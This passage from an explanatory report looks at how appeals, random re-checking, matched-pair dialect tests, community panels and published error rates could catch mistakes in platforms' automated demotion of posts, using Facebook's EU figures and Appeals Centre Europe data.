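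In the last row, which uses roughly the complaint rate from Facebook's EU figures, nearly nine in ten mistakes still go uncorrected. The real share corrected may be higher, because people whose posts were acceptable probably complain more often than people who broke the rules. The 123,100 demotions Facebook lifted would be about a third of its mistakes if 30% of its 1.2 million demotions were wrong, and about a sixth if 60% were. Meta doesn't publish the share of demotions that were mistakes.

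### How people experience appeals

When a platform doesn't tell people that it has demoted their posts, they have to guess. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Nicholas on how users had concluded that they were shadowbanned. Most often, they had noticed a drop in engagement (44%) or checked from a second account (42%). Since engagement can fall for other reasons, some people will complain about demotions that never happened, and others will miss real ones because they assume the post was dull.

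Being able to appeal doesn't necessarily make people trust the outcome. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment on automated moderation. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and asked participants to rate how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision seemed and how much control they felt. None of the forms improved these ratings. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision itself, the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the aim of moderating content.

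The experiment measured people's perceptions, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct mistakes, but it suggests that many people want to challenge more than the decision on one post. As a follow-up, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held design workshops with members of communities that had had trouble with moderation, described in *Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021). Participants proposed giving their communities more representation in the system and improving how platforms communicate with users, among other changes.

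### Mistakes that a second reviewer repeats

Representation matters because some errors come from the rules or from assumptions about what counts as hostile. A reviewer who reads the whole council report will probably notice that the threat is a quotation. But if a platform's policy treats a reclaimed slur as hateful whoever uses it, a careful reviewer will uphold the hateful label. A second model built on the same base model may uphold the label even when the policy allows the word.

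Suppose authors appeal 1,000 wrong demotions. In 600 of them, the classifier misread a quotation or a joke. In the other 400, it treated ordinary phrases in one dialect as hostile. Reviewers correct 90% of the misreadings, but they also tend to see the dialect's phrases as hostile, so they correct only 10% of those errors. They reverse 580 decisions, or 58%, which is close to the rate in Facebook's EU figures. No one could tell from that overall rate that speakers of the dialect lose 90% of their appeals.

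Facebook's figures for removed posts are consistent with such a pattern but don't prove it. It restored posts after 55% of complaints about nudity and only 12% of complaints about hateful conduct. People made about half of the first decisions on hateful conduct, while software made most of those on nudity, so the hateful-conduct decisions may have been more accurate. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35 of the 77 hate-speech removals it reviewed (45%), but those cases came from users persistent enough to go to an outside body, so that rate isn't directly comparable with Facebook's 12%. The centre applies the platform's own policies, though with reference to human rights, so it can't do much about a bad rule.

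Meta tracks how many people appeal and how often they win, and its engineers may investigate when the numbers look abnormal. This should help with sudden failures, such as a bug in late 2025 that, according to Meta, briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. But a bias that has been in the system for years wouldn't make the numbers look abnormal, so this tracking could miss it.

### Ways to catch more mistakes

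Platforms and regulators could add several safeguards, which differ most in whether they depend on an author noticing the problem.

| Design | What it would catch | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of demotion | Mistakes that authors can recognise | More appeals to review | Spammers learn when to change tactics |
| Review by a person or an unrelated model | Misreadings by the first model | Staff time or a second supplier | Errors in the policy survive |
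| Fast route for news organisations | Wrong labels on reports that are still news | Reviewers on call | Someone must decide who counts as news |
| Group complaints | Patterns that one author can't see | Time spent collecting cases | Groups choose which cases to submit |
| Random re-checking | Mistakes that nobody appeals | Regular paid reviews | Checkers may share the platform's assumptions |
| Matched-pair tests | Unequal treatment of dialects and languages | Native speakers to write the pairs | Two versions are rarely exact equivalents |
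| Community panels | Misunderstood speech and bad rules | Members' time and exposure to abuse | Members disagree, and someone must choose them |
| Published error rates | Poor results hidden by an average | Enough checks for each group | Platforms define errors differently |

Facebook's EU figures give an idea of how much staff time notice and appeal would take for demotions. Apart from fact-checks, demotions led to 219,408 complaints in six months, about a tenth as many as removals did. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take about 11,000 hours, or six months' work for 13 full-time employees. Meta said at the time that around 40,000 people worked on safety and security. The demotion figures don't include a category for spam, so they can't be used to test the objection that notices help spammers.

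A second model would be cheaper still, but it would help only if it made different mistakes. Using a different supplier doesn't guarantee that, since unrelated models often give the same wrong answers. A platform could collect 1,000 posts that people have confirmed were wrongly flagged, run several candidate models on them and choose the one that corrects the most mistakes without also clearing real violations. It should check the results for each dialect separately, for the reason shown in the 58% example.

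For news, speed matters as much as accuracy. Suppose the council report would draw 100 readers an hour on its first day and 600 in total afterwards, and a demotion cuts its readership by 90%. If the platform corrects the label after an hour, the newspaper loses 90 readers. If it takes a day, the loss is 2,160, and after 65 days it is close to the maximum of 2,700. Meta says its median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide, so typical decisions might already be quick enough. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and Meta doesn't report news organisations' complaints separately.

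Civil society organisations have already used group complaints to try to get posts taken down. Three of them, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 disputes and overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of them. It did so in 84% of those from the Slovak group, digiQ, mostly over posts in Slovak that filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. These rates don't measure platforms' overall accuracy, because the groups chose the cases, but they show a pattern that a single complaint could not. The centre passed summaries to the EU for a report on systemic risks. The immediate effect was small, since the centre knew of only a handful of cases where a platform had carried out its decision. A press association could now use the same route for demoted news reports.

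In random re-checking, reviewers estimate precision by judging a random sample of labelled posts, whether or not anyone has complained about them. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the precision and n is the number of posts checked. With 1,000 posts, the margin is at most 3.1 percentage points, and at 91% precision it is 1.8. The margin barely depends on how many posts the platform has labelled, so an estimate for Maltese needs no more checks than one for English. Checking 1,000 posts in each of the 24 official EU languages on four topics would take 4,800 hours at three minutes a post, or about three people's work for a year.

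Meta already measures precision worldwide, and may have two people check a post and a third settle disagreements, according to its *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Instagram's figure was above 87% in the third quarter of 2025, so accuracy may have improved as language models took over more of the work, though Meta doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes. Publishing the same measure by language would mainly require larger samples.

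Re-checking labelled posts can't measure the abuse a classifier misses. In the million-post example, only 1,000 violations remain among 971,200 unlabelled posts, so a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about one violation. Reviewers would need to read nearly 100,000 posts to find 100 violations. A platform could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts with scores just below the threshold, then adjusting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

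A matched-pair test needs fewer posts because each pair compares two versions of the same message. Suppose native speakers write 1,000 harmless messages in both standard English and a dialect. The classifier flags only the dialect version in 60 pairs and only the standard version in 20. If it treated the two versions alike, those 80 pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tests. The versions have to match in tone as well as meaning, and some of the "translated" AAE tweets that Harvey and colleagues examined did not. Other speakers could rate both versions before the test and discard pairs that differ in tone or meaning.

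Community panels are the most direct remedy for errors in the rules. Das and colleagues' work in Bangladesh suggests that a community's explanations can improve a model's answers, though it didn't test the effect on enforcement. Panels wouldn't settle every case, because members may disagree as much as Chance and colleagues' annotators did about the n-word. A platform could demote a post only when a large majority of the panel considers it abusive, which would protect disputed speech but also spare some real insults.

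The EU already requires platforms to publish accuracy figures by language, but most of the eight platforms Trujillo and colleagues studied didn't fully comply. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat gave figures by country, which can hide results for a minority language in a national average. YouTube reported that its systems caught 0.15% of violations in users' content, while X reported 98.65%. Different definitions are a more likely explanation than a real gap of that size. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks of the files before publication.

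Better guidance may come from the Oversight Board. On October 1, 2026, the Board published *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which announced an inquiry into language-model moderation and asked for public comments on appeals, audits and languages with few resources. The Board says it has had early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's new system, which is more access than any outside researcher has described. It plans to issue guidance for the whole industry but doesn't appear to have done so by early December 2026.
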